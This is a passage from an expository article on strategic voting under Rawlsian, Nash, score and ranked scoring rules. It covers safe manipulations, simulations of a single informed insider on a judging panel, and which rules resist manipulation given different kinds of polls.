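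The paper also defines two cruder manipulations, abstaining and reporting the exact opposite of one's views. With graded ballots and the Rawlsian rule, neither can benefit the voter. If the sincere winner w beat an option x that the voter prefers, the others' lowest grade for x is below their lowest grade for w, so x still loses to w if the voter abstains. Reversing the ballot only raises w relative to x. The voter can gain only by lowering w's grade far enough to block it.

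### Products behave the same way, sums do not

For the Nash rule, let P(x) be the product of the other voters' grades for x. Then y beats x when g(y) × P(y) is greater than g(x) × P(x), or

g(y) / g(x) > P(x) / P(y).

The voter's ballot matters only through the ratio on the left. If a new ballot lowers or preserves the ratio of the worse option's mark to the better one's for every pair of options, no worse option can overtake a better one. Voter 1's exaggerated ballot meets this requirement because it lowers the ratio of B to A from 0.6 to 0.1 and the ratio of C to B from a third to a tenth. In the original profile, A wins with a product of 0.12 to B's 0.035. In the variant, A's product is 0, and B wins with 0.035 to C's 0.004.

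Lowering grades while keeping their order is enough for the Rawlsian rule, but not quite enough when grades are multiplied. If voter 1 lowers B from 0.6 to 0.3 but C only from 0.2 to 0.19, the ratio of C to B nearly doubles. Suppose the other voters' grades multiply to 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. The sincere ballot then puts B ahead by 0.12 to 0.08, and the new one puts C ahead by 0.076 to 0.06. The lower the voter ranks an option, the larger the proportion by which its grade has to fall.

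Under score voting, option y beats x when the others' total for y exceeds their total for x by more than the voter's own gap, g(x) − g(y). A false ballot is therefore safe only if it leaves every gap between neighbouring options at least as wide as it is on the sincere ballot. Voter 1's gaps are 0.4 between A and B, 0.4 between B and C, and 0.2 between C and D. They add up to 1, which is the whole scale, so voter 1 cannot widen one without narrowing another.

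Narrowing the gap between two options always risks electing the worse one. Say the voter prefers x to y and narrows the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.1. If the other voters put y ahead of x by 0.25 and leave everything else far behind, the sincere ballot elects x and the false one elects y. So under score voting with at least two other voters, no false ballot is safe for someone who uses the full scale and knows nothing about the others. The above-average ballot from the previous section is a good bet, but it can still backfire.

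The product of the grades ranks options in the same order as the sum of their logarithms, so the Nash rule is a kind of score voting in which a grade of 1 counts for 0 points, 0.1 for −1, 0.01 for −2 and 0 for minus infinity. Because this scale has a top but no bottom, a voter can widen all the gaps at once by moving every option except the favourite further down.

Moulin gives formulas for the family of rules that runs from the sum to leximin, and these show exactly where safe manipulation becomes possible. The first rules in the family add up u^p, where u is a person's utility and p is above 0 and at most 1. Each person then contributes between 0 and 1, so the argument against safe manipulation works as it does for the plain sum. Next comes the Nash rule, which adds up logarithms, followed by the rules that add up −1/u^q for a positive q. Under all of these later rules, a grade near 0 counts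 for an unlimited negative amount, and Voter 1's exaggerated ballot is safe. Giving more weight to the badly off therefore creates a safe manipulation only when the weight is large enough for a single 0 to outweigh any amount of support from everybody else.

### Coarse scales and scales without a zero

Real ballots have a limited number of grades, which makes information about the other voters useful again. Suppose grades are whole numbers from 0 to 10. Voter 1's sincere grades are 10, 6, 2 and 0, and the lowest ballot that keeps this order is 10, 2, 1 and 0. This ballot elects A in the original profile, where the lowest grade A gets from the other voters is 3.

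But if voter 2 had given A a 1, B would win with the 2 from voter 1. Voter 1 would have to give B a 0 to elect A outright. That is risky because in the variant, where A's lowest grade is 0, B's lowest grade would also be 0. All four options would then tie if voter 1 also gave C a 0, and C would win if voter 1 gave it a 1. So voter 1 needs to know whether the others' lowest grade for A is 0 or 1. On a yes-or-no ballot, where an option needs everyone's approval, there is no small positive grade, so the voter has to decide outright whether to block B.

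Removing the zero makes no difference to the Rawlsian rule, provided the scale remains fine-grained. The rule uses only the order of the grades, so on a continuous scale from 1 to 5 the lowest grade, 1, does what 0 did before. Removing the zero does affect the Nash rule, because the largest possible ratio between two of a voter's grades is now 5. The gaps between the logarithms of the grades therefore share a bounded range, as the gaps between grades do in score voting, and no false ballot is safe.

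With each utility u in the example converted to a grade of 1 + 4u, sincere ballots still elect B in both profiles. If voter 1 gives A a 5 and the rest a 1, the products in the original profile are 28.6 for A and 11.4 for B, so A wins. In the variant they are 13 for C, 11.4 for B and 11 for A, so the winner is C, which voter 1 values at only 0.2. An organiser who wants the Nash rule to protect the badly off without allowing risk-free manipulation can therefore start the scale at 1, though this also weakens the protection for anyone who would have written a 0.

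### What one voter can take from the rest

A voter who knows the other ballots can elect any option that nobody else graded 0 by giving it a 1 and every other option a 0. That option's score is then the lowest grade the other voters gave it, which is above 0, and every other option scores 0.

A single strategic voter can lower the worst-off voter's utility by almost the whole scale. Imagine 100 voters, of whom 99 rate B at 1 and A at 0.01. The last voter rates A at 1 and B at 0.99. Everybody rates C at 0. With sincere ballots, B wins with a lowest grade of 0.99. If the last voter writes 0.001 for B, A wins with a lowest grade of 0.01, and the worst-off voter's true utility falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The manipulator gains 0.01, while the other voters lose 98.01 in total. Under score voting, a lone manipulator could reduce their total utility by at most 1.

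A single low grade is less likely to block an option under the Nash rule than under the Rawlsian rule. In this electorate the 99 others' grades for A multiply to 10 to the power of −198, and their grades for B multiply to 1. Giving B a grade of 0.001 doesn't change the result, and any grade above 0 that would block B is smaller than anyone would think of writing. The manipulator would have to give B a 0, which is not safe without knowing that nobody else has given A a 0. So safe manipulation under the Nash rule mostly helps small groups, or voters whose preferred option already has wide support.

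Any one of the 99 could have prevented the loss by rounding 0.01 down to 0, since an option that somebody has graded 0 can win only through a tie. A voter whose sincere grade is 0.01 gets this protection only by exaggerating slightly.

### When everyone exaggerates

If all three voters in the running example grade the options 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0 in their own order of preference, the outcome is better than one might fear.

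| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

B wins again, as it does with the variant voter 3. Because everyone now writes the same four numbers, an option's lowest grade depends only on its worst rank on any ballot. B is second on every ballot, and every other option is third or fourth on at least one.

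Voter 1 could try again by cutting B to 0.001, which elects A with 0.01. But voters 2 and 3 prefer B to A, and either can respond by giving A a 0. B is then the only option without a 0, and nobody can do better by changing their own ballot. If voter 1 also gave B a 0, the result would be a draw among all four options, which voter 1 values less than B.

There is also a bad equilibrium in which each voter gives a 1 to their favourite and 0 to the rest. Every option then has at least two 0s, so no single voter can lift any option above 0. With a fair draw, voter 1 expects 0.45, voter 2 expects 0.5 and voter 3 expects 0.475, and each would have done better with B. Voters avoid this if they keep a small positive grade for their second choice, which is another reason to prefer the ordered ballot to the crude one.

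In a large electorate, the Rawlsian rule usually fails to pick a winner, whether or not voters exaggerate. On a normalised scale every ballot contains a 0, so an option avoids a 0 only if it is nobody's least favourite. If there are four options and each voter is equally likely to rank any of them last, the chance that at least one option gets no 0s is 22% with ten voters and about 1% with twenty. With more voters than that, all four options nearly always tie at 0.

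Leximin breaks these ties by comparing grades from the bottom up. Since every option's lowest grade is 0, the option with the fewest 0s wins. If each voter gives a 0 only to their least favourite, this is the same as negative voting, the ranked rule that elects the option placed last by the fewest voters. The small grades above 0 matter only if options tie for the fewest 0s. If all voters use the same small grades, leximin then counts next-to-last places, and so on up the ballot.

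Voting theorists call this ranked version generalised antiplurality. Ianovski and colleagues point out that it maximises Rawlsian welfare when only rankings are available. *How should we score athletes and candidates* (2019) shows that, among rules that give points for places and break ties with further rounds of points, it is the only one with two properties. Removing an option that everybody ranks last never changes the order of the others, and an option that more than half of the voters rank last always finishes last.

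Leximin lets a voter give a 0 to more than one option. Once the number of 0s decides the result, a voter who has seen a poll has a reason to give a 0 to every option they want to defeat. Whether the other grades are 0.01 or 1 makes no difference, so the rule becomes approval voting, in which a 0 means disapproval and any other grade means approval.

The large electorate from the previous section is split 36%, 32% and 32% between the three types of voter. Under Laslier's leader rule, the first type gives a 0 to everything but A, the second gives 0s to A and D, and the third gives 0s to A and C. B gets 0s from 36% of the voters, A from 64%, and C and D from 68% each, so B wins by the same margin as under approval voting. Leximin therefore turns into negative voting when voters exaggerate without knowing which options are in contention. When they do know, it turns into approval voting, which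 keeps little of Rawls's idea.

### Which ranked rule serves the worst-off

Negative voting can also stand in for the Rawlsian rule when voters are honest but can only rank the options. In *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) ask which rule for ranked ballots elects options with the highest expected sum of utilities, and which elects those with the highest expected minimum. They assume that voters rank sincerely and that all utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution.

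The best rule for maximizing the sum of utilities gives each place points in proportion to the average utility of an option in that place. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a voter with four options values them on average at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 from first to last. The steps are equal, so the best rule is the Borda count.

The minimum is harder because it can't be split into a separate contribution from each voter, and the exact solution may not be a points system. Apesteguia and colleagues therefore approximate the distribution of utilities at each place by an exponential distribution with the same average. Each voter then contributes 1 divided by the average utility of the place they give an option, and the option's expected minimum is 1 divided by the sum of these contributions. With the averages above, the contributions are 1.25 for a first place, 1.67 for a second, 2.5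 for a third and 5 for a last, and the option with the smallest sum wins. Going from third to last raises an option's sum six times as much as going from first to second. The rule, converted to points between 0 and 1, compares with the familiar ones as follows.

| Points for place | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borda count (best for the sum) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
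| Approximately best for the minimum | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Negative voting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The best rule for the minimum is therefore a Borda count adjusted towards negative voting. *On the Justice of Voting Systems* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, 2006), an earlier working paper by the same three researchers, had found this for the smallest case, in which two voters choose among three options. It calculates that a rule between Borda and negative voting picks the option with the highest minimum 78.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for Borda, 70% for negative voting and 61.7% for plurality. Negative voting does worse than Borda here partly because two voters often dislike the same option most, which leaves the other two tied. In larger groups the best rule moves closer to negative voting.

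In these models, a voter's last-ranked option still has an average utility of 0.2, and some voters may value theirs much more. On a normalised scale, an option would be worth exactly 0 to everyone who ranked it last, and in a large group the minimum would be 0 for every option. The results therefore depend on comparing voters' unnormalised utilities.

These ranking rules also depend on honesty. Using the points from the third row of the table, sincere rankings in the running example give B 2.67, A 2.33, C 1.67 and D 1. If voter 1 ranks B last, in the order A, C, D, B, then B falls to 1.78 and A wins. In the variant, the same false ranking gives C 2.56, B 1.78, and A and D 1.67 each, so C wins and voter 1 would have done better to be honest. A ranking has only one last place and one place above it, and moving an option down always moves another up. Voters who rank therefore need some information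 about others to manipulate safely, unlike voters with fine grades. When they have it, the loss can still be large. In simulations by Ianovski and colleagues, a manipulator did the most damage under rules that discriminate mostly among the lower places.

Hartman and colleagues work out how much a voter must know to manipulate negative voting safely. An honest voter ranks their least favourite option last, and the obvious manipulation is to rank the second least favourite last instead. This is safe only if the least favourite cannot win. With n voters and m options, the ballots contain n last places, so some option must have n/m or fewer. Once the voter knows that more than n/m others rank the least favourite last, it cannot win, and the manipulation is safe. With 100 voters and four options, about 25 known ballots are enough. Plurality requires 51, and every other rule that gives fixed points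 for each place requires a number roughly between those two, so negative voting is the easiest of these rules to manipulate safely.

Its results vary unusually widely when everybody votes strategically. Demeze and colleagues calculate what share of a large electorate prefers the strategic outcome to the sincere one, again counting only outcomes that no group could improve on. With three options, the share is between a half and two thirds under both plurality and the Borda count. Under negative voting, it ranges from a third to the whole electorate. As the number of options grows, the lower limit falls towards zero, while the upper limit stays at the whole electorate.

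False ballots can make everyone better off under negative voting because the rule ignores most of what people want. If all voters prefer a to b and b to c, and all vote honestly against c, then a and b tie with no votes against them, and a tie-break may choose b. If a few people vote against b instead, a wins, which everyone prefers. Demeze and colleagues conclude that a planner who hopes for the best should choose negative voting and one who fears the worst should avoid it. Anyone who adopts the Rawlsian rule out of concern for the worst case presumably belongs to the second group.

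### Can manipulation help the worst-off?

When everyone else is sincere, manipulating the Rawlsian rule can never raise the lowest utility, because the sincere winner already has the highest minimum utility of any option. Manipulation can raise it under other rules, such as plurality. In the seven-voter example from the first section, the sincere winner, a, is the last choice of four voters, so the lowest utility is 0. If the two supporters of c vote for b, b wins. Nobody ranks b last, so the lowest utility rises to the lowest that any voter assigns to b.

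Ian MacIntyre, a long-standing defender of strategic voting, studied its effects under majority decision-making. MacIntyre (1993), in *Manipulation under majority decision-making when no majority suffers and preferences are strict*, gives conditions under which manipulation harms no majority, and others under which a majority gains. He then considers how far manipulation is still desirable once welfare can be compared between people, either by the Rawlsian standard or by the strength of their preferences. *Pareto improvements by Pareto strategic voting under majority voting* (1995) adds that, for particular preferences, all voters can gain if all of them vote strategically. Its voters are either extremely cautious, judging a set of possible winners by its worst member, or extremely hopeful, judging it by its best. The cautious voters' maximin rule describes their attitude to their own risks,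 not a view of justice between people. MacIntyre (2002), in *Cheers For Democracy*, goes furthest, arguing that misrepresentation need never harm any majority and that democracy even demands strategic voting.

Under the Rawlsian rule, a manipulation can benefit a majority while hurting the worst-off. Suppose 99 voters rate A at 1 and B at 0.5, a hundredth rates A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, and every other option gets a 0 from at least one voter. If everyone votes sincerely, B wins because its lowest grade is 0.5 and A's is 0.4. Any one of the 99 can elect A by grading B at 0.1 instead. Each of the 99 then gains 0.5, and the sum of utilities rises from 50.1 to 99.4. The hundredth voter loses 0.2 and becomes the worst-off, with a utility of 0.4. The manipulation is a clear improvement by majority or by sum, but a strict Rawlsian must call it a loss because the lowest utility has fallen from 0.5 to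 0.4.

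## A panel with one informed insider

Ianovski and colleagues simulate small panels, such as a hiring committee or the judges of a contest, to estimate how much harm to expect from one strategic voter. A hand-built example can prove that such a voter is able to hurt the group, but it gives little idea of how much harm is typical. The standard panel has ten members. Nine vote honestly, and the tenth sees their ballots before casting the ballot that gives that member the best result.

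The members rank the options instead of grading them, and a scoring rule assigns points to each place on a ballot. Such rules can only approximate the graded rules of the earlier sections, and how they do so largely determines how much power the insider has.

### Points for places

The study compares 15 scoring rules:

- the Borda count, and three truncated versions that give points only to the top half, the top quarter or the top five places
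- four approval rules, which give one point to every option in the top half, the top quarter or the top five places, or to the first place alone (plurality)
- six geometric rules
- a ranked version of the Nash rule.

In a geometric rule, each step up the ballot is worth p times the step below it. If p is 1, all steps are equal and the rule is the Borda count. If p is above 1, the steps grow towards the top and the rule is convex. With five options and p = 2, the places are worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. If p is below 1, the steps shrink towards the top and the rule is concave. With p = 0.5, the places are worth 15, 14, 12, 8 and 0 points, up to scaling.

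*How should we score athletes and candidates* derives this family from the requirement that removing an option everybody ranks first, or one everybody ranks last, must not change the order of the rest. Within the family, only the rules with p at or below 1 guarantee that an option most voters rank last never wins, which gives anyone who worries about unhappy voters a reason to prefer a concave rule.

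As p approaches 0, the geometric rules turn into generalised antiplurality, the ranked counterpart of leximin. Ianovski and colleagues use p = 0.5 as a stand-in, but the match is loose because two next-to-last places then count against an option about as much as one last place. A strict Rawlsian would want one last place to outweigh next-to-last places from all ten voters, which requires a p below about 0.1.

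In the ranked Nash rule, an option's points for a place are the logarithm of its Borda points, so adding points stands in for multiplying Borda points. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so Ianovski and colleagues set the points for last place at minus n times the logarithm of the top Borda score, where n is the number of voters. With ten voters and five options, a first place adds log 4 and a last place subtracts 10 × log 4. Nine first places can't make up for one last place, so any option with a last place loses to any option without one.

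### Burying the front-runner

Suppose ten judges rank five skaters, V, W, X, Y and Z. Eight judges rank them in that order, and a ninth ranks them V, X, W, Y, Z. The tenth judge is the insider, whose honest ranking is W, V, X, Y, Z.

The insider can find the best ballot without trying all 120 rankings. For each skater they prefer to the honest winner, they test a ballot that ranks that skater first and the others from weakest to strongest. If that ballot doesn't elect the chosen skater, no ballot will. In this example, the insider only needs to move V from second place to last and leave the others in order.

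| Rule | V, honest insider | V, buried | W | Winner after burial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 9 | 9 | 1 | V |
| Geometric, p = 2 | 152 | 145 | 84 | V |
| Borda count | 39 | 36 | 30 | V |
| Geometric, p = 0.5 | 149 | 135 | 139 | W |
| Nash rule | 13.6 | −1.4 | 10.9 | W |

Nine of the ten judges think V is the best skater, but V loses under the two rules meant to protect the minority.

Ianovski and colleagues measure welfare from the honest rankings on a scale from 0 to 100. Borda welfare is the winner's average position, where first place counts as 100 and last place as 0. Rawls welfare is the winner's position on the ballot that ranks it lowest. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the winner's Borda points across all voters, as a percentage of the highest possible score. When W replaces V as the winner, Borda welfare falls from 97.5 to 75, Rawls welfare from 75 to 50 and Nash welfare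 from 97 to 74.

The size of the first step explains the difference between the rules. If every honest judge puts V first and W second, each gives V a lead equal to the first step, while the insider can give W a lead equal to the whole scale. Dividing the scale by the first step therefore shows how many such judges one insider can overrule.

| Rule | 10 options | 30 options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 0 |
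| Geometric, p = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric, p = 1.2 | 4 | 5 |
| Borda count | 8 | 28 |
| Geometric, p = 0.8 | 25 | 2,580 |
| Geometric, p = 0.5 | 510 | about 537 million |
| Nash rule | any number | any number |

Under the Nash rule the number has no limit because the penalty for a last place grows with the size of the panel.

Both the Borda count and the number of judges limit the harm. As under score voting, one insider can lower the others' total by at most one full scale. Borda welfare averages the same points that the Borda count adds up, so the insider can lower it by at most 10 points out of 100 on a panel of ten, and by at most 1 point on a panel of 100. The same limit applies to a concave rule in its own points, but places near the top of the ballot differ by so few of those points that one full scale can equal a great many places. The switch from V to W lowered Borda welfare by 22.5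 points.

### Nine models of preferences

How often an insider gets such a chance depends on how similar the voters are. Ianovski and colleagues generate rankings in nine ways. Seven are theoretical:

- Impartial culture makes every possible ranking equally likely, independently for each voter.
- The three Euclidean models place voters and options at random points on a line, in a square or in a five-dimensional cube. Each voter ranks the options by distance, nearest first.
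- The two Mallows models start from a reference ranking, which one can think of as the truth. The probability of a ballot is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of options that the ballot puts in the opposite order from the reference. A φ near 0 means near-unanimity, and a φ of 1 is impartial culture. The study uses 0.8 and 0.5.
- The mixed Mallows model has two reference rankings, chosen at random, and each voter follows either with equal probability.

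The other two models come from data. One is a Mallows mixture that earlier researchers fitted to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The other draws ballots at random from the judges' rankings at a skating event. Judges usually agree on the winner, so Ianovski and colleagues picked the event with the most disagreement.

In the theoretical models, the panel always has ten voters and the number of options varies from 3 to 100. In the data-based models, there are always 10 options for sushi and 30 for skating, and the number of voters varies from 3 to 100. For each combination of settings, the winner's welfare is averaged over 10,000 simulated elections, first with every voter honest and then with one insider.

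### Which rules come out best

The table gives the best rules for a panel of ten that includes an insider, when there are more than ten options. Where two rules share a range, one is the best and the other is nearly as good but much simpler.

| Preferences | For Borda welfare | For Rawls welfare | For Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | Borda (under 25 options), top-half Borda (over 25) | Geometric 0.5; top-half approval (at 100) | Nash rule (under 40), Borda or top-half approval (over 40) |
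| Euclidean, 1 or 2 dimensions | Borda (under 12), top-half approval (over 12) | Top-half approval | Top-half approval |
| Euclidean, 5 dimensions | Top-half Borda; top-quarter approval (over 95) | Top-half approval | Top-half approval (under 40), top-half Borda (over 40) |
| Mallows, φ = 0.8 | Geometric 1.2 | Borda (under 25), top-quarter approval (25 to 65), geometric 1.2 (over 65) | Nash rule (under 15), geometric 1.2 (over 15) |
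| Mallows, φ = 0.5 | Convex geometric, plurality | Top-five approval | Geometric 2, plurality |
| Mixed Mallows | Top-half Borda; top-quarter approval (over 30) | Top-quarter approval | Top-five approval (under 20), top-quarter approval (over 20), top-half Borda (over 80) |

With one insider on the panel, the rules designed for Rawls and Nash welfare are rarely the best at maximizing them. The geometric rule with p = 0.5 is best for Rawls welfare only under impartial culture. The Nash rule is best for Nash welfare only under impartial culture and, with fewer than 15 options, under one Mallows model. These rules do well when all voters are honest, as expected, but they lose the most welfare when the insider votes strategically.

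Researchers often treat impartial culture as the worst case for manipulation, because random ballots produce close results that one voter can tip. Ianovski and colleagues found that manipulation does fairly mild harm in this setting. That makes sense, since a close runner-up is usually nearly as good for the group as the winner.

In the Euclidean models, options near the centre are reasonably close to everybody, so they do well on all three measures and rank in the top half of most ballots. If the panel gives one point to each option in the top half, the central options get nearly all the available points, and the insider can do little more than choose among them. In five dimensions, the Borda count comes second for Rawls and Nash welfare, again ahead of the rules designed for those measures.

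The convex rules do better in the Mallows models because their large first step lets the option at the top of the reference ranking build a lead that one ballot cannot overturn. Concave rules let the insider bury that option, at least when there are few options. As options increase, the harm disappears under every rule. Voters still disagree about the top few options, but these are all so near the top of a long ballot that it hardly matters which one wins. Ianovski and colleagues' explanation, that voters become likely to agree on the top places, isn't quite right. According to a formula in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024), a voter in the model with φ = 0.8 ranks the truly best option first 22% of the time with ten options and 20% with a hundred, and on average places it about 4th out of 10, or 5th out of 100.

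Boehmer and colleagues warn experimenters about this effect. With φ = 0.8, a typical ballot reverses 35% of the pairs in the reference ranking with ten options, but only 7% with a hundred. A simulation that keeps φ fixed while adding options therefore also makes the voters more alike. Boehmer and colleagues find that real rankings behave more like a version of the model that adjusts φ to keep the share of reversed pairs constant. So the convex rules' success with long ballots may be partly due to this feature of the model.

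With the sushi data, all the rules converge on fatty tuna as the number of voters grows, though the Nash rule does so most slowly. The insider does noticeable harm only under the Nash rule and the strongly concave rules, where one voter can effectively veto a kind of sushi.

The skating data are the hardest test of resistance, because one skater is best on all three measures and every sensible rule elects that skater if the judges are honest, so any loss is due to the insider. Plurality does very well. The convex rules are vulnerable on small panels, but from about ten judges the honest ballots begin to outweigh the insider's. The Borda count needs about fifty. Under the concave rules the danger never goes away, and a single insider among 100 judges can still force a worse winner. These results fit the estimates from dividing the scale by the first step. With 30 options, those estimates showed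 that one insider could outvote at most 5 unanimous judges under the convex rules in the table, 28 under Borda, and thousands or more under the concave rules. The simulated thresholds are somewhat higher because real judges are not unanimous.

Resistance to manipulation alone is a poor reason to choose a rule. Plurality is one of the few rules whose winners regularly get better when there is an insider, probably because an insider whose favourite has no chance of winning switches to an option that others also like. But plurality is still consistently among the worst rules for welfare unless the voters largely agree. Asking voters to rank only their top five options also works badly when there are many options, because the results become more like those of plurality.

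### Would a real insider do as much harm?

The simulated insider knows all nine other ballots, but a real one can manage with fewer. A result of Hartman and colleagues implies that on a panel of ten, six known ballots can be enough to make swapping one's two least favourite options safe, as long as the rule gives different points for the last two places. Their result on how many known ballots are too few offers small panels little protection, since with three options and ten voters it shows only that knowing one ballot is not enough.

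The simulated insider also never makes a mistake. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, set up almost the same situation to test language models as insiders. One of five voters sees the other four ballots and chooses among three to five options, and a program checks every possible ballot to find the best. The paper reports baselines but no results for any model. In elections where manipulation could help, a ballot picked at random succeeded 27% of the time under plurality and 13% under Borda. So an insider who knows the other ballots but can't work out the right one to cast will usually fail.

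The other judges on the simulated panel do not respond to the insider's manipulation. In the skating example with p = 0.5, one of V's supporters could respond by moving W to last place. W would drop to 125 points and V would win again with 135. Under the Nash rule, the same response makes things worse for V's supporters. V and W would each have a last place and X would have none, so X would win, although all ten judges prefer V to X. V could win only if three supporters acted together, each ranking a different one of W, X and Y last. A study with one manipulator therefore overstates the harm where opponents can easily retaliate, and it may understate the harm under a rule with a veto.

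Measuring welfare by ranks also distorts the losses, because it treats every step on a ballot as equally large. In the running example with voters 1, 2 and 3, B is second on all three ballots, and A is first on one and third on two. If A replaces B, Borda welfare falls by 11 points, but average true utility falls by only 3, from 0.60 to 0.57. The lowest utility falls by 20 points, compared with 33 when measured by ranks. The error would be reversed for a panel whose members dislike their second choice almost as much as their last.

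The choice of preference models is one of the study's strengths. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 years of papers from three artificial intelligence conferences. More than half of the papers with ranked ballots used impartial culture, which researchers agree is unrealistic, and 16% used it alone. For realistic data, the guide recommends Mallows models, Euclidean models with at least two dimensions, and urn models, in which each ballot drawn makes similar ballots more likely. Ianovski and colleagues use all of these except urn models.

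In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) measure the insider's power in the worst case instead of on average. They count how many extra honest voters with the same preferences the insider would need to do as well as by lying. Under the Borda count, this is the number of options minus two, so 8 for ten options, however large the electorate. Under plurality, it is about half the electorate, or 50 for 100 voters. Their general bound for scoring rules is 510 for the geometric rule with p = 0.5 and ten options. They also prove that either Borda or plurality has the lowest number of any scoring rule, depending on the numbers of voters and options.

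*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) compares the same two rules for panels that must produce a full ranking, and plurality looks safer in that setting. With ten options, one voter can gain about 25 on the paper's utility scale under Borda, or any other rule that gives each place fewer points than the one above, but at most 8 under plurality. The example behind the larger figure has one voter for each possible ranking, so with ten options it requires 3.6 million voters whose ballots leave every option tied.

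Berker and colleagues find that under top-half approval, which did well in the Euclidean simulations, no number of friends voting honestly can always match the effect of one strategic vote. In their proof, every voter has the same ranking. The top two options tie because both get a point from every voter, and the tie-break picks the second choice. Extra honest ballots never break the tie, but a single voter can elect everybody's first choice by moving the second choice to the bottom.

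## Voters who know only a poll

Unlike the insider on the panel, who saw nine ballots before casting the tenth, most voters see only a poll, which leaves many possible elections in their information set. A more detailed poll leaves fewer, and how much it reveals often determines whether a voter can misreport without risk.

In *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011) call a false ballot a dominating manipulation if, within the set, it never does worse than the sincere ballot and sometimes does better. A voter who refuses all risk will cast a false ballot only if it dominates the sincere one.

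### Three polls of the same three voters

Suppose a pollster asks the three voters of the running example for their grades, gets honest answers and publishes one of three summaries.

| Published | Original profile | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Front-runner | B | B |
| Totals | A 1.7, B 1.8, C 1.2, D 1.0 | A 1.3, B 1.8, C 1.6, D 1.0 |
| Pairwise majorities | B beats A, C and D; A beats C and D; C beats D | B beats A, C and D; C beats A and D; A beats D |

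Under score voting, voter 1 can't safely gain from a false ballot by knowing only that B is the front-runner. A is the only option voter 1 prefers to B, so a useful false ballot has to widen the gap between A and B beyond 0.4. But D might be just behind B, so a safe ballot has to keep B at least 0.6 above D. No ballot can do both, because the two gaps would add up to more than 1, the length of the whole scale.

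If C led the poll instead, voter 1 could raise B from 0.6 to 1 and leave the other grades alone. Only B's total would change, so either C would still win or B would, and voter 1 prefers B. If D led, no ballot could give voter 1 a worse result, so voter 1 might as well give B and C a 1 too. Under score voting, a voter who sees a front-runner poll can manipulate without risk only if they like at least two options better than the front-runner.

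Voter 1 can subtract their own sincere grades from the totals to get the other two voters' combined grades, and then work out the result of any ballot they might cast. In the original profile, giving a 1 to A alone elects A. In the variant, no ballot gets voter 1 a better result than B.

The pairwise majorities contain no grades, but with only three voters they are nearly as useful. In the original profile, two of the three voters prefer A to C. Voter 1 is one of them, so at least one of the others also grades A above C. The remaining voter can grade C above A by at most 1, so C leads A by less than 1 on those two ballots combined. If voter 1 gives A a 1 and C a 0, C's total stays below A's. The same holds for D. The ballot with a 1 for A alone therefore dominates the sincere ballot, because it always elects A or B and elects A whenever the sincere ballot would have.

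In the variant, both other voters prefer C to A, so that ballot is no longer safe. Voter 1 can still lower C from 0.2 to 0. This changes the result only if C would have won, and it could backfire only by making D win. But D cannot overtake A, because at least one other voter prefers A to D. So this ballot also dominates, although B wins either way here. If voter 1 had seen the totals, they would have had no reason to lower C, so extra information can remove an incentive as well as create one.

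These tricks work only in a tiny electorate. Among 101 voters, a majority of 51 may slightly prefer A to C while the other 50 prefer C by almost the whole scale, which puts C's total score nearly 50 points ahead of A's.

### Which rules resist which polls

In *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information*, Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues answer the same question for ranked rules, partly by filling gaps in earlier work by Reijngoud and Endriss. The rules in the table include k-approval, under which each voter approves exactly k options; the Copeland rule, which elects the option with the most head-to-head wins minus losses; and the ranked maximin rule, which scores each option by how many voters back it in its worst head-to-head contest. Despite its name, ranked maximin is not the Rawlsian rule. "Open" means that in some election some voter has a dominating manipulation.

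| Rule | Front-runner | Pairwise majorities | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Open | Resists, with enough voters | Open |
| k-approval, with at least two options left out | Open | Resists, with enough voters | Open |
| Negative voting | Resists | Not covered | Open |
| Borda count | Open | Open | Open |
| Copeland | Open | Open | Open |
| Ranked maximin | Open | Open, but resists when every option loses some contest | Open |

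The proof for k-approval and a front-runner poll uses the move voter 1 makes when C leads. A voter whose top k + 1 options all trail the front-runner can approve the (k + 1)th choice instead of the kth. No option the voter likes less than the front-runner gains a vote, and the newly approved option may have been one vote short of winning.

Negative voting resists manipulation by voters who know only which option leads a poll, because each voter has only one vote against. If a voter's least favourite option leads, a sincere vote already counts against it. If another option leads, moving the vote to that option may let the least favourite win.

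In a large electorate, knowing only the pairwise majorities gives voters too little information about plurality scores to help them manipulate. Whatever majorities the poll reports, Endriss and colleagues can construct an election that fits them and in which the voter's favourite is barely ahead of the option the voter likes least. Taking a vote away from the favourite would then let the least-liked option win, so no false ballot dominates the truthful one.

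They also prove that a rule open to manipulation under one poll is open to it under any more detailed poll, as long as both reveal the winner. If a false ballot dominates under the vaguer poll, it helps in at least one possible election and hurts in none. When the true election is one where it helps, the more detailed poll leaves a smaller set of possible elections that includes the true one and none where the ballot hurts, so the ballot still dominates. More detail can remove the incentive to lie in a particular election, as it did for voter 1, but there will still be some election where a voter has that incentive.

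A voter's ability to manipulate depends largely on whether the poll includes their own answer. Conitzer and colleagues note that most rules, including plurality, are immune to manipulation when a voter knows only who wins on the other voters' ballots. A plurality voter whose worst option leads on those ballots cannot rule out that their favourite is one vote short, so voting for another option is risky. In the model of Endriss and colleagues, the poll includes the voter's sincere answer. If the worst option leads there, the voter's favourite has lost even with their vote, so switching to their second choice cannot make the result worse for them.

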